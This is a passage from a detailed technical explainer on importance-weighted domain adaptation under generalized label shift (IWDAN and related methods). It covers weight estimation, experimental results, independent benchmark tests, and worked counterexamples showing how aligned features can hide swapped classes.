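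5. For each source example in the batch, add h's vector of class probabilities to the column of C that belongs to the example's true class. For each target input, add h's vector to μ.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the rest of the epoch. Then divide C and μ by the number of examples and solve the quadratic program for the weights.
7. Take the average of the old weights and the solution as the new weights, and return to step 2.

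Step 5 adds up probabilities, not predicted labels. The moment equation still holds because, under GLS, the average probability vector within a class is the same in both domains. The averaging in step 7 limits how much one bad estimate can change the weights. If the program returned (1.4, 0.6) every time in the shared example, the weight for class 1 would go from 1 to 1.2, 1.3 and 1.35, halving its error with each update. In practice, the solution changes as g changes. Tachet des Combes and colleagues found that averaging worked better than replacing the weights with each new solution, and they used an equal mix of the two throughout without tuning it.

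The estimate is less accurate than the moment equation implies. Because g and h change after every batch, C and μ mix the outputs of many slightly different networks. A more serious problem is that C is computed on the same examples used to train h. If the network has memorized those examples, C is nearly diagonal even if the network makes mistakes on new source examples, so the estimate no longer corrects for those mistakes. In the pneumonia outbreak, the estimated rate would then be 6.4%, the share of patients flagged, instead of the true 5%. Computing C on held-out source examples would avoid this.

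The extra computation is negligible. The quadratic program has 65 unknowns for Office-Home, one per class, and the algorithm solves it about 100 times in a run of tens of thousands of gradient steps. On the Office sets, the algorithm updates the weights only every 15 passes because one pass through a small dataset gives few examples per class.

### What the classification loss targets

Under GLS, training should aim for a low worst-class error W on the source, because the bounds depend on it. The published classification loss multiplies the usual loss on each source example by 1/(k P(Y=y)), where k is the number of classes, so that every class has equal influence on average, however rare it is. In the shared example the factor is 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1, so the loss doesn't change. In the August pneumonia data it would be 500 for sick patients and about 0.5 for healthy ones.

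This loss targets the average class error, while the theorems use the worst class error, W. A classifier that is perfect on 64 of Office-Home's 65 classes and always wrong on the last has an average class error of 1.5% but a W of 1. W is at most k times the average, so it goes to zero if the average does, but with many classes the average has to be very small to guarantee a small W.

It isn't clear whether w also belongs in the classification loss. In the public NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Tachet des Combes and colleagues, one reviewer asked how a formula with source class proportions in its denominator related to the worst-class error, and where its w came from. The classification loss in the published main text has no w, but the appendix still includes w in the loss for the kernel version of the method.

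The choice of loss matters when classes overlap. For the 90/10 target discussed earlier, the published loss leads to the classifier that errs on 20%, while a loss weighted by w alone leads to the one that always predicts class 1 and errs on 10%. The second classifier is more accurate overall on this target, but it misclassifies every example of class 2.

### IWCDAN and IWJAN

The same weights can be used in other alignment methods. IWCDAN adds them to CDAN, whose discriminator receives Z̃, the products of the representation Z with h's class probabilities. Because Z̃ is a function of Z, GLS also implies Q(Z̃) = P^w(Z̃). IWCDAN's loss is IWDAN's with Z̃ in place of Z.

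Tachet des Combes and colleagues argue that CDAN already enforces a weak form of GLS. If h were perfect in both domains, the position of the nonzero block in Z̃ would give the true class, so the discriminator would in effect compare the domains class by class. If class proportions were also equal, making the domains indistinguishable to the discriminator would align the classes. This argument requires accurate predictions on the target, which are the goal of adaptation.

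IWJAN builds on the joint adaptation network (JAN), which uses a kernel distance in place of the discriminator's output. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two examples are, and JAN multiplies the similarities from several layers of the network. The squared distance is the average similarity between source examples, plus the average similarity between target examples, minus twice the average similarity across domains. IWJAN multiplies the similarity of each source pair by both examples' weights, and that of each cross-domain pair by the source example's weight.

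Suppose the kernel is 1 when two examples lie in the same class region and 0 otherwise, and Z separates the classes and satisfies GLS. The unweighted distance in the shared example is 0.50 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08, so JAN penalizes this representation. With the true weights, the distance is 0.58 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.58 = 0. The training is still adversarial because the kernel has its own trainable layers, which change to increase the distance.

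### The 2020 experiments

The first test used handwritten digits. Tachet des Combes and colleagues drew 50 random lists of ten fractions between 0.1 and 1, one per digit, and used each list to subsample the classes once in the source (MNIST) and once in the target (USPS), which gave 100 tasks. They rejected some draws by hand so that the Jensen-Shannon divergence between class proportions was spread fairly evenly from 0.006 to 0.095. (The divergence in the shared example is 0.021.) IWDAN beat DANN on all 100 tasks, by 6.55 percentage points on average, and IWCDAN beat CDAN on 94, by 2.25 points. The gains grew with the divergence, as expected from the lower bound on the combined error.

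The evaluation also covered 21 standard tasks. These included the digit tasks in both directions, Visda (synthetic images to photographs, 12 classes), Office-31 (31 classes of office objects from three sources) and Office-Home (65 classes in four styles, from clip art to photographs). Class proportions differ only modestly between domains in these datasets, and the gains were also modest. IWDAN improved on DANN by 1.2 to 2.7 points, IWCDAN on CDAN by 0.1 to 1.1, and IWJAN on JAN by 0.2 to 0.6.

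To create a larger shift, they then removed 70% of the source examples in the first half of the classes. The table shows target accuracy in percent after this removal, averaged over tasks and five runs. The last column shows results for an idealized version that is given the true weights.

| Cut dataset | No adaptation | DANN | IWDAN | IWDAN with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
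| Visda | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Office-31 | 75.7 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Office-Home | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

DANN barely outperforms an unadapted network on the two Office sets, while IWDAN gains 5.8 to 9.3 points over DANN. (The paper's text reports a gain of 5.6 for Office-Home, but its scores imply 5.8.) On the cut sets, IWCDAN gains 2.3 to 5.6 points over CDAN, and IWJAN gains 2.0 to 6.5 over JAN.

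The per-digit results fit the theory closely. In the USPS-to-MNIST task described earlier, the target has a surplus of the digits 0 to 4. DANN labeled 26% of the target's threes as fives, 18% of its fours as nines and 16% of its ones as eights, in each case mistaking a digit with a surplus for one without. IWDAN raised the accuracy on threes from 63% to 88%, on fours from 78% to 97% and on ones from 71% to 98%, but lowered it on sevens from 94% to 82%. The worst-class error on the target was 37% for DANN, 18% for IWDAN and 7% with the true weights.

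On the cut sets, estimated weights gave 64% to 83% of the improvement that true weights gave. The share was lowest on Office-Home, which has the most class weights to estimate. Tachet des Combes and colleagues take the strong results with true weights as support for enforcing GLS. The results show that correct class proportions help, but not that training achieved GLS. Under GLS, the target error can't exceed the worst-class source error. With true weights, the target error on the cut Office-Home tasks still averages 39%, so in at least some of these tasks, either some source class has a large error or GLS fails.

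### Which of the two losses does the work

IWDAN changes both the domain loss and the classification loss. An ablation on the digits adds one change at a time, using the true weights:

| Cut digits, accuracy in percent | Starting from DANN | Starting from CDAN |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 83.2 | 88.2 |
| Weighted classification loss only | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| Weighted domain loss only | 94.4 | 93.2 |
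| Both | 94.5 | 94.8 |

For DANN, the weighted domain loss accounts for nearly the whole gain. For CDAN, both changes help, and the domain loss helps more.

On the uncut digits, weighting the classification loss as well as the domain loss does little for DANN, but the ablation gives no good reason to think it does harm. Adding it changes the score from 95.31 to 95.27 with true weights and from 94.35 to 94.90 with estimated weights. One NeurIPS reviewer objected that it seemed to hurt, because the weighted domain loss alone scored 95.31 and the full IWDAN scored 94.90, but the first score comes from a run with true weights and the second from a run with estimated ones.

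The ablation also suggests that the classification loss used in the experiments may have included w. The variant that changes only this loss scored 84.52 on the cut digits with true weights and 84.20 with estimated ones. If the loss contained no w, the choice of weights would not affect this variant. However, random variation between runs could also explain so small a difference.

### Scores that require target labels

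Every accuracy in these experiments is the best test accuracy reached at the end of any epoch. Finding that epoch requires target labels, which someone deploying the method doesn't have, so the reported accuracies are higher than a user should expect from either method. Tachet des Combes and colleagues chose this measure to be fair to the baselines, because DANN's accuracy peaks early and then declines as the features align. This is a reasonable way to compare the methods. On the cut digits, IWDAN improved steadily, so reporting both methods' accuracy at the last epoch would have widened the gap.

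Tuning raises a similar problem. The same NeurIPS reviewer asked where the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) came from, whether the baselines and the weighted versions used the same ones, and what the rule was for stopping training. According to the published appendix, all settings are the defaults from the code released with DANN, CDAN and JAN, with no further search. If anything, this favors the baselines. But some defaults are specific to a task. Two of the six Office-31 tasks, for example, have their own learning rate, and it's hard to see how anyone would have picked it without looking at target accuracy. The reviewer found that the response only partly settled the concerns and left the score unchanged. Another reviewer called the improvement "minute", which is fair for IWCDAN on the standard sets but not for IWDAN on the cut ones.

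Another weakness is that the larger shifts come from cutting down half of the source classes, which makes the source unbalanced while the target stays fairly balanced. This imbalance is visible in the labeled source data, so resampling can correct it without estimating anything about the target. The comparison omits the natural baseline for these datasets, which is plain DANN on a rebalanced source. The objection is weaker for the digit tasks that altered the target.

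### Independent tests

Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, avoided this by changing the class proportions only in the target. They took 56 source-target pairs from 14 image, text and tabular datasets and gave each target five levels of shift in its class proportions, from none to severe, with two random draws per level. They trained more than 30,000 models on the resulting 560 pairs. For the main results, they used no target labels to choose settings or stopping points. They chose when to stop by accuracy on held-out source data and followed the original papers for the settings specific to each method.

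The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over all levels of shift. The benchmark calls IWDAN and IWCDAN "IW-DANN" and "IW-CDANN", and CDAN "CDANN".

| | Source only | DANN | IW-DANN | CDANN | IW-CDANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 image datasets | 68.9 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| Income prediction | 77.4 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 78.2 | 78.4 |
| Hospital readmission | 57.6 | 56.4 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
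| Toxic comments | 86.9 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 87.2 |

The weights make almost no difference on average. On individual image datasets, the effect ranges from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 2.0. On Office-Home and Visda, which also appear in the 2020 experiments, it is at most 0.3 points in either direction. These averages include mild shifts, where the weights have little to correct. But Garg and colleagues report that under severe shifts, both weighted methods often do worse than a network trained on the source alone, though they improve somewhat on the unweighted versions.

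A simpler correction worked better in the same tests:

1. Resample the source so that every class is equally common.
2. Before each epoch, predict the target labels and resample the target so that every predicted class is equally common.
3. Train DANN, or any other adaptation method, on the two balanced sets.
4. At the end, estimate the target proportions with the help of held-out source data, multiply h's class probabilities by them and rescale.

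If the predictions in step 2 were correct in the shared example, both domains would become 50/50, and marginal alignment would no longer conflict with classification. Step 4 would then restore the 70/30 proportions. On the image datasets, the correction raised DANN's average accuracy from 70.9% to 71.8% and CDANN's from 71.4% to 72.3%. For large shifts, the gains were often 2 to 10 points. But on satellite images, where DANN was already about 9 points worse than the source-only network, the correction lowered DANN's accuracy from 60.1% to 54.5%.

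With unlimited data, weighting and resampling should be equivalent. Garg and colleagues suggest that they differ in practice because large networks can become insensitive to weights after many epochs. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss, whatever the weights. This explains why weighting the classification loss may have little effect. It extends to the domain loss, whose weighting produced most of the gain in the 2020 ablation, only if the discriminator can also memorize which domain each training example came from.

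The choice of stopping rule may account for part of the contrast with the 2020 results. When Garg and colleagues chose the stopping point by target accuracy, measured accuracy rose by about 2 points on image data and 8 on tabular data, and both gains grew with the severity of the shift. A deployer can apply a source-based rule, but such a rule could especially disadvantage adversarial methods, since source accuracy can keep improving while target accuracy falls.

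The benchmark's version of IWDAN also differs slightly from the published one, because it multiplies the classification loss by w alone. The networks were ResNets with 18 or 50 layers, a DenseNet with 121, and DistilBERT for text, all modest by current standards. Most of the image networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Features from much larger pretrained models may need less alignment, so the rankings might not hold for those models.

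### Training without a fragile weight estimate

Balancing by predicted class predates IWDAN. Tan, Peng and Saenko (2019), in *Generalized Domain Adaptation with Covariate and Label Shift CO-ALignment*, drew equal numbers of source examples from each class for every batch. They also trained on the most confident few percent of target predictions within each predicted class, because a single cutoff would let the easy classes dominate. Their classifier stores one prototype per class, a vector representing a typical member, and classifies an input by its similarity to the prototypes. An adversarial step moves the prototypes toward nearby target examples and then gathers target examples around the prototypes. The method needs no class weights, but it assumes that the predicted labels give roughly the right target proportions.

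Wu and colleagues tested a method called IW-DIP that estimates the weights before alignment, using features that are invariant across several labeled source domains. It then aligns the reweighted source with the target. The weights therefore don't depend on the alignment they are meant to guide, but the method needs more than one labeled source domain.

In *Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift*, Kirchmeyer, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2021) question adversarial training itself. They point out that it is notoriously unstable, particularly in applications such as spam filtering that lack a well-established network design, and that forcing features to be invariant can make the target classes harder to tell apart. They also consider GLS hard to guarantee while the features are still being learned, so they prefer to fix the feature map before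 alignment.

The approach is still used in fields where researchers want to measure the label proportions themselves. *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (Kharuk, 2026) extends it from classes to a continuous label, the energy of a cosmic-ray shower. The source is a simulation, the target stands in for experimental data, and physicists want to know the distribution of energies in the target. In a toy detector with nine stations, plain DANN handled errors in the simulation as long as the two energy distributions agreed. When they differed, it biased the measurement by pulling the reconstructed energies toward the simulated distribution. Kharuk therefore reweights the simulated events during training so that the network's estimates of the two energy distributions match, much as the moment equation does for predicted classes.

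Kharuk also addresses how to choose a model without target labels. The result can depend sharply on the weight given to the domain loss, and no quantity available during training shows whether adaptation has worked. Kharuk proposes training each configuration several times from different random starting points and picking one whose runs agree. In every case in the toy experiment, this rule found a configuration within 25% of the best that target labels would have identified. Disagreement between runs is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, because all the runs could settle on the same wrong assignment of target examples to classes.

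## How features can match while classes are mixed up

GLS implies that the source distribution of Z, reweighted with the true class weights, equals the target distribution. IWDAN relies on the converse, but equal distributions do not imply GLS in general, because they can have the same total mass at each point of the feature space with different mixes of classes there.

### When a match does imply GLS

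Tachet des Combes and colleagues give two theorems that lead from a match back to GLS. Theorem 3.3 requires every class to occur in the target and the feature space to divide into one region per class. All examples of a class must lie in that class's region, in the source and the target alike. If the target distribution of Z then equals the source distribution reweighted by the true class weights, Z satisfies GLS. The proof is short:

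1. Take any part E of the region for class y. Because the distributions match, E contains the same share of the target as of the reweighted source.
2. Only class y ever lies in E. The target share is therefore Q(Y=y) Q(Z ∈ E | Y=y), and the reweighted source share is w_y P(Y=y) P(Z ∈ E | Y=y), which equals Q(Y=y) P(Z ∈ E | Y=y).
3. Divide both by Q(Y=y). The two distributions of class y agree on every part of its region, so they are equal.

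The theorem holds without assuming that the weights are the true ones. If the distributions match under some weights w̃, taking E to be the whole region gives Q(Y=y) = w̃_y P(Y=y), so w̃ must be the true weight vector.

The theorem depends on a condition on the regions that amounts to assuming adaptation has already worked. The condition has two parts, and only the first can be checked. The first is that the source classes have separate regions, which a classifier with no source errors shows. The second is that target examples of each class lie in the same region as source examples of that class. If this holds and the distributions match, every classifier with zero source error also has zero target error, because target examples then occur only where source examples do.

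Tachet des Combes and colleagues concede that the condition may seem strong. They defend it as consistent with the goal of reducing errors, since such regions exist only if Z allows a perfect classifier. That is true, but it is uncertain whether Z allows one classifier to be perfect in both domains. In the public NeurIPS reviews of their paper, one reviewer doubted that the condition holds in real adaptation problems. The reviewer also wrote that GLS requires preventing "label switching", and that the paper does not address this. The second complaint is fair, because no term in IWDAN's losses favors the correct assignment of target classes over a switched one.

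Theorem 3.4 replaces the regions with error rates. Let γ be the smallest class proportion in the target and w_max the largest class weight. For any classifier h on Z, the total variation distance between P(Z | Y=y) and Q(Z | Y=y) is, for every class y, at most

[w_max ε_P + ε_Q + √(8 JS(P^w_Z, Q_Z))] / γ.

The terms come from comparing how much of class y any part E of the feature space contains in the target and in the reweighted source. Replacing the true class with the predicted class changes the target share by at most ε_Q. Whether a point lies in E and is predicted as y depends only on Z, so moving from the target to the reweighted source changes the probability of this event by at most TV(P^w_Z, Q_Z). The square root is an upper bound on this distance. Switching back from predicted to true classes in the reweighted source changes the share by at most w_max ε_P. Dividing by Q(Y=y), which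 is at least γ, turns shares of the whole domain into probabilities within the class.

If the source error is zero and the distributions match, only the ε_Q/γ term remains, so a target error of zero implies GLS. The bounds on the worst-class error give the converse, so the two are equivalent under these conditions. But someone without target labels wants to infer target accuracy from invariance, and this characterization does the reverse.

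The bound is also informative only when the target error and the mismatch are both small. In the shared example γ is 0.3, so a target error of 3% limits the distance to 0.1, and a target error of 30% or more gives no limit. A Jensen-Shannon divergence of only 0.01 adds √0.08/0.3, or about 0.94, to the bound, although half of that would be enough because TV is at most √(2 JS). With Office-Home's 65 classes, γ can't exceed 1/65, so the bound becomes uninformative once the target error passes about 1.5%.

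### Three mix-ups in the shared example

Suppose g separates the source classes, with class 1 in region A and class 2 in region B, and h makes no mistakes on the source. Of 1,000 target examples, 700 belong to class 1 and 300 to class 2. Suppose also that the target examples in each region are distributed like the source examples there. Then the domains match whenever the two regions contain the right shares of target examples.

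| | Target class 1 in A / B | Target class 2 in A / B | Class weights in use | Share in A, reweighted source and target | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alignment | 700 / 0 | 0 / 300 | (1.4, 0.6) | 70% | 0% |
| Full swap | 0 / 700 | 300 / 0 | (0.6, 1.4) | 30% | 100% |
| One-way move | 500 / 200 | 0 / 300 | (1, 1) | 50% | 20% |
| Even exchange | 400 / 300 | 300 / 0 | (1.4, 0.6) | 70% | 60% |

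In the full swap, every target example lands in the wrong region, so the classifier mislabels all of them. It assigns 30% of the target to class 1, so μ = (0.3, 0.7). The table C has 0.5 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, and the moment equation gives w = (0.6, 1.4). With these weights, 30% of the reweighted source is in A, the same share as in the target. An ideal discriminator therefore performs at chance, and the next update leaves the weights unchanged.

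In the one-way move, 200 target examples of class 1 lie among source examples of class 2. Each region holds half of the target, so the estimated weights are (1, 1). This is the best outcome that fully successful DANN training can reach. IWDAN can stop here too. It starts with every weight equal to 1, so if the first epoch led to this arrangement, the update would leave the weights unchanged and IWDAN's domain loss would stay the same as DANN's.

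Someone who knows the target proportions can fix the weights at their true values, (1.4, 0.6). This excludes the full swap and the one-way move, since neither puts 70% of the target in A. It does not exclude the even exchange, in which 300 examples of class 1 trade places with all 300 examples of class 2. Region A still contains 700 target examples, but only 400 of them belong there, and all 300 examples in B are in the wrong region.

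More generally, let s be the share of the target that belongs to class 1 but lies in B, and let t be the share that belongs to class 2 but lies in A. The target error is s + t, and h assigns a share of 0.7 − s + t to class 1. Learned weights adjust to whatever share h predicts, so the features can match for any s and t. Matching under the true weights requires s = t, which still allows any target error from 0 to 60%.

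Known proportions help even less when there are many classes. With k classes, there are k(k − 1) ways to put an example in a wrong region, but knowing the proportions gives only k − 1 equations. For Office-Home, that makes 64 equations for 4,160 unknown shares. The true weights rule out every outcome that only permutes whole classes, except permutations among classes that are equally common in the target.

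IWCDAN and IWJAN can have the same problem as IWDAN. The input to IWCDAN's discriminator, Z̃, is a function of Z, so it matches across domains whenever Z does. The features that IWJAN's kernels compare also match if they are computed from Z. A limit on g can prevent a mix-up. If source and target images never coincide, a flexible enough g can treat the target images separately and map them to any representation. Where the images do coincide, g has to give identical images the same representation.

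Wu and colleagues call a feature label-flipping if its correlation with membership in some class has opposite signs in the source and the target. Membership in region A is label-flipping in the full swap and also in the even exchange, where A contains 57% of the target's class 1 and all of its class 2. In the one-way move, A contains 71% of class 1 and none of class 2, so the correlation with class 1 stays positive even though the error is 20%. A check for flipped correlations would therefore miss some mix-ups, even if target labels were available. Wu and colleagues write that there is no practical way to check whether marginal alignment has found the truly invariant features, and that nobody knows how to identify such features reliably with the GLS algorithms.

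### Published counterexamples

In the example by Zhao and colleagues where the source and target errors always add up to 1, two classes of equal size are fully swapped. Source inputs are numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 belong to class 1. Target inputs are drawn uniformly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 belong to class 1. On these inputs, a classifier that predicts class 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no mistakes in either domain.

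Now let g add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so they match exactly. But source class 1 fills the upper half of that interval and target class 1 the lower half, so any prediction at a point is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Because each class makes up half of each domain, the true weights are (1, 1) and reweighting changes nothing.

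If g instead sends a target input x to 2 − x, the domains match just as well, GLS holds and the target error can be zero. This map is also smoother, because it can rise to 1 at x = 0, stay there until x = 1 and then fall, whereas the failing map has to drop from 1 to 0 in the gap between the domains. A training procedure that favors smooth functions would probably find the smoother map. But if the target labels were reversed, the training data would be the same and the smoother map would fail.

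*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows that even a simple g can go wrong. Inputs are points in a square centered on the origin, and a point belongs to class 1 if its second coordinate is positive. Source points fill the upper left and lower right quadrants, and target points fill the other two. The only choice for g is which coordinate to keep, and h must be a threshold.

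Each coordinate, taken alone, has the same distribution in both domains. Keeping the second one gives no errors anywhere. Keeping the first one also gives no source errors, because in the source a negative first coordinate always goes with a positive second one. In the target the relation is reversed, and every prediction is wrong. Both solutions reach a loss of exactly zero, one with a target error of 0 and the other with a target error of 1. (The printed example mixes up the indices of the two features at this point.)

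Covariate shift holds in this example because the same rule labels every point in both domains, and a perfect invariant representation exists. Even under these favorable assumptions, the data don't identify that representation.

Changing the example's proportions reproduces the full swap in the table. If 70% of the target points lie in the upper right quadrant and 30% in the lower left, the moment equation gives weights of (1.4, 0.6) with the second coordinate and (0.6, 1.4) with the first, and both fit exactly. Someone who knew that class 1 was more common in the target could pick the right coordinate, but knowing the class proportions would not help if they were equal.

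### Coverage and lost information

Johansson and colleagues draw two lessons from such cases. One concerns support, the set of inputs that can occur. Under covariate shift, source labels are enough to learn the target if the source support contains the target support, even if the two distributions differ. In their example, the source and target quadrants don't overlap, so the source labels carry no information about the target without a further assumption. Dropping a coordinate makes the features overlap perfectly but doesn't supply the missing information.

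They also show that a distance between distributions is a poor measure of how well the source covers the target. In their example, a standard kernel distance is smaller when part of the target lies outside the source than when the source covers the whole target, although only the fully covered problem can be solved without further assumptions.

The other lesson concerns what g discards. Their upper bound on the target error has three terms:

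- the source error, reweighted by how much more common each representation is in the target
- the extent to which target representations lie where source ones are rare
- the information about the class that g loses in the target beyond what it loses in the source.

Estimating the first two terms doesn't require target labels, but estimating the last one does. The first two terms are zero for both coordinates. The last is 0 for the second coordinate and 1 for the first, so the difference between success and failure comes entirely from the unobservable term.

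That term is zero if g is invertible, meaning one can recover the input from its representation. But an invertible g can't bring separate domains together. As a compromise, Johansson and colleagues suggest penalizing the loss of information needed to reconstruct the input, and they conjecture that the unobservable term is larger for less invertible maps. The number-line example shows a limit of this idea. Its g only shifts each domain, so a decoder that knows the domain can reconstruct every input perfectly even though the classes are reversed.

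### When the classes overlap

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) raises a different objection, that class-conditional alignment can be the wrong goal. In its example, the input takes finitely many values, a fixed function gives the class, and noise flips some labels at a fixed rate. Only the distribution of inputs changes between domains. The raw input is then a good representation, because the probability of each class given the input never changes. Yet for almost every pair of input distributions, only a constant representation has the same distribution within each class in both domains. A method that required exact class-conditional alignment would therefore have to discard all the useful information in the input.

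For example, suppose that in the two-valued representation the probability of class 1 is the same in the target as in the source, 80% at a and 20% at b, but 62% of the target is at a. Class 1 then makes up 57.2% of the target. The share of class 1 at a rises from 80% in the source to 87% in the target, and the share of class 2 at a rises from 20% to 29%, so GLS does not hold. The source classifier still has an error of 20% on the target.

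This makes a third target with the same unlabeled data as the two with errors of 20% and 48%. The moment equation again estimates the share of class 1 as 70%, and the reweighted source again matches the target exactly. Here, though, reweighting would distort the probabilities. It would raise the probability of class 1 at a from the correct 0.80 to 0.90.

The objection has limits. It depends on the label noise, because without noise the labeling function itself satisfies GLS. It also concerns exact equality. In the two-valued case the class distributions differ by only 0.07 and 0.09 in total variation, so a method that aligned them approximately might do little harm. And the setting is covariate shift, whereas the usual argument for GLS is about tasks in which the class causes the features. (In the same appendix, Arjovsky and colleagues put the accuracy of marginal alignment on the 50/50 to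 90/10 shift at no more than 20%. The correct ceiling is 60%.)

Overlap also widens the range of outcomes that fit the data when the target proportions are known. If 70% of the target is in class 1, 62% of the target is at a, and v is the share of the target's class 2 at a, then the source classifier's error on the target is 0.08 + 0.6v. Since v can be anything from 0 to 1, the error can range from 8% to 68%, even though the weights are correct and the match is perfect. GLS holds only when v = 0.2.

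If the weights are also learned, the error can be anything from 0 to 100%. The estimated class shares can be wrong even when there are no errors on the target. If all of class 1 is at a and all of class 2 is at b, then class 1's true share is 70%, the share of the target at a. The moment equation puts it at 83% because it corrects for errors that don't occur in the target.

Neither theorem helps here. Theorem 3.3 does not apply because overlapping classes have no separate regions. Theorem 3.4 gives a limit of (1.4 × 0.2 + 0.2)/0.3 = 1.6 even when GLS holds exactly and the true distance is zero. Overlap does have one small advantage, which is that the reweighted source always has between 20% and 80% of its mass at a, so a target outside that range can't match under any weights. With fully separated classes, a target with any share at a can match. But training pushes g to remove this kind of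 mismatch.

### How often training ends in a mix-up

These examples prove that mix-ups are possible. They were built by hand, and they don't show how often gradient descent produces one.

In a related experiment, Johansson and colleagues trained DANN with MNIST as the source and a copy of MNIST as the target, then removed one digit class after another from the target. DANN's target error rose steadily, although a network trained only on the source should do well here because the source completely covers the target. When the target was MNIST-M (the same digits laid over photographs), DANN helped while the shift was small, but as more classes were removed it became no better than a source-only network.

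They then froze DANN's features and fitted a new classifier to them with target labels. This classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on target labels. The features still separated the target's digits, so most of the error came from applying the source's decision rule to those features. Mixed-up classes would produce this result, but so would a decision boundary that had shifted for some other reason.

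Tachet des Combes and colleagues list both the confusions and the estimated weights for the cut digit task from USPS to MNIST, which allows a closer look. The table compares four networks on IWDAN's confusion of sevens with nines. For the network trained with the true weights, the last two columns show what the moment equation would have estimated from its predictions.

| | Sevens labeled seven | Sevens labeled nine | Estimated weight for sevens (true value 0.70) | Estimated weight for nines (true value 0.66) |
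|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 73.5% | 2.5% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| DANN | 94.1% | 2.1% | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| IWDAN | 82.1% | 11.2% | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| IWDAN with true weights | 92.7% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The confusion is rare without adaptation, so IWDAN probably did not inherit it from the source classifier. It nearly disappears when training uses the true weights, so the network can tell sevens from nines. Most likely, adaptation moved a small share of the target sevens in among the nines, without moving nines the other way. IWDAN's weights give the reweighted source about a fifth too few sevens and a fifth too many nines. A target with some of its sevens among the nines also appears to have too few sevens and too many nines, so the domain loss does less to move those sevens back. It is impossible to tell from the final numbers whether the wrong weights or the misplaced sevens came first.

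Not every confusion affects the weights this way. IWDAN also labeled 9% of threes as fives, but its weight for fives was exactly right.

The course of training fits this account. Tachet des Combes and colleagues tracked the distance between the estimated and the true weights. For DANN, the distance shrank at first and then grew, as matching the domains pulled the estimates toward 1. For IWDAN, it shrank steadily but stopped at 0.38, compared with 0.12 for the network trained with the true weights. They suggest that a different averaging factor or update schedule might close the gap. This might work if it leads to better weights before the features match. After that, no schedule can help, because every update returns the weights already in use.

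On this task IWDAN labeled 94% of the target correctly, which rules out any large mix-up. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also report never seeing their method do significantly worse than its unweighted version. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because they give averages over five runs and the share of runs that beat the baseline, not the number of runs that mixed up classes. Five runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. On the cut Office-Home tasks, where IWDAN mislabels 42% of the target, the averages don't separate mix-ups from ordinary mistakes.

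### The starting point and the network

Complete swaps seem to be rare on digits, plausibly because the same g processes both domains. Even before alignment, a target four tends to land nearer to source fours than to source eights, and an unadapted network labels about 75% of the target digits correctly. If alignment moves each target example only a short way, most of them end up near source examples of their own class. The argument is weaker for the harder image tasks, where an unadapted network is right about half the time.

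Without adaptation, the network recognized only 18% of the nines, while IWDAN recognized 94%. Sevens were rarely confused with nines before adaptation but often were afterward. Accuracy before adaptation therefore doesn't predict which classes adaptation will harm.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues discuss initialization only briefly. At the start, one class usually dominates the network's predictions, so the first estimates of the weights are poor. They think how the weights change later probably depends on regularities in the data, the properties of deep networks, and how both interact with stochastic gradient descent.

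The design of the network also matters in principle. Using separate feature maps for the source and the target can make GLS easier to achieve, but it removes the shared processing that favors the correct assignment. If the target's map is flexible enough, it can send fours to the region for eights as easily as to the region for fours. A small shared network doesn't guarantee the correct assignment either, since the two-coordinate example fails even with a very simple g.

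### Training signals that cannot reveal a mix-up

In all three mix-ups of the shared example, the quantities that people usually monitor look as they would after a correct alignment:

- Source accuracy, overall or per class, on training or held-out data, is perfect. No target example enters the calculation.
- The discriminator's loss is at its chance level, because the target matches the reweighted source. A stronger discriminator would do no better.
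- The moment equation fits exactly, with positive weights that imply proportions adding up to 1.
- The weights stay the same from one epoch to the next.
- The classifier is as confident on the target as on the reweighted source, because its confidence depends only on Z.

Anyone who already knew the target class proportions could detect the full swap and the one-way move, because their weights imply that class 1 makes up 30% and 50% of the target, respectively, instead of 70%. The proportions would not help detect the even exchange, which gives the labeled source representations and the unlabeled target representations exactly the same distributions as correct alignment does. No statistic computed from these representations can therefore distinguish the two cases. Detecting the exchange requires either more labels or an assumption about how target inputs relate to source inputs before g maps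 them to representations.

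## Aligning classes with optimal transport and kernels

Methods based on optimal transport try to avoid matching the wrong classes without target labels by assuming that the correct pairing of source and target classes requires the least movement. Kernel methods instead compare the domains one class at a time, using predicted target labels.

### Moving probability at the least total cost

Optimal transport is the problem of turning one distribution into another with the lowest total transport cost. A transport plan specifies how much probability P_ij to move from source location i to target location j. If c_ij is the cost of moving one unit from i to j, the best plan minimizes the total Σ_ij P_ij c_ij. The amounts can't be negative, those leaving i must add up to the source probability at i, and those arriving at j must add up to the target probability at j. When the cost is the distance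 between i and j, the smallest total is called the Wasserstein distance.

In the shared example, suppose Z is a single number. Source class 1 lies at 0 and source class 2 at 10. The new scanner adds 2 to everything, so the target classes lie at 2 and 12. With the true weights, the source shares are 70% and 30%. The best plan moves each class by 2, for a transport cost of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2. Sending all of class 2 to 2 and an equal mass from class 1 to 12 would raise the transport cost to 6.8.

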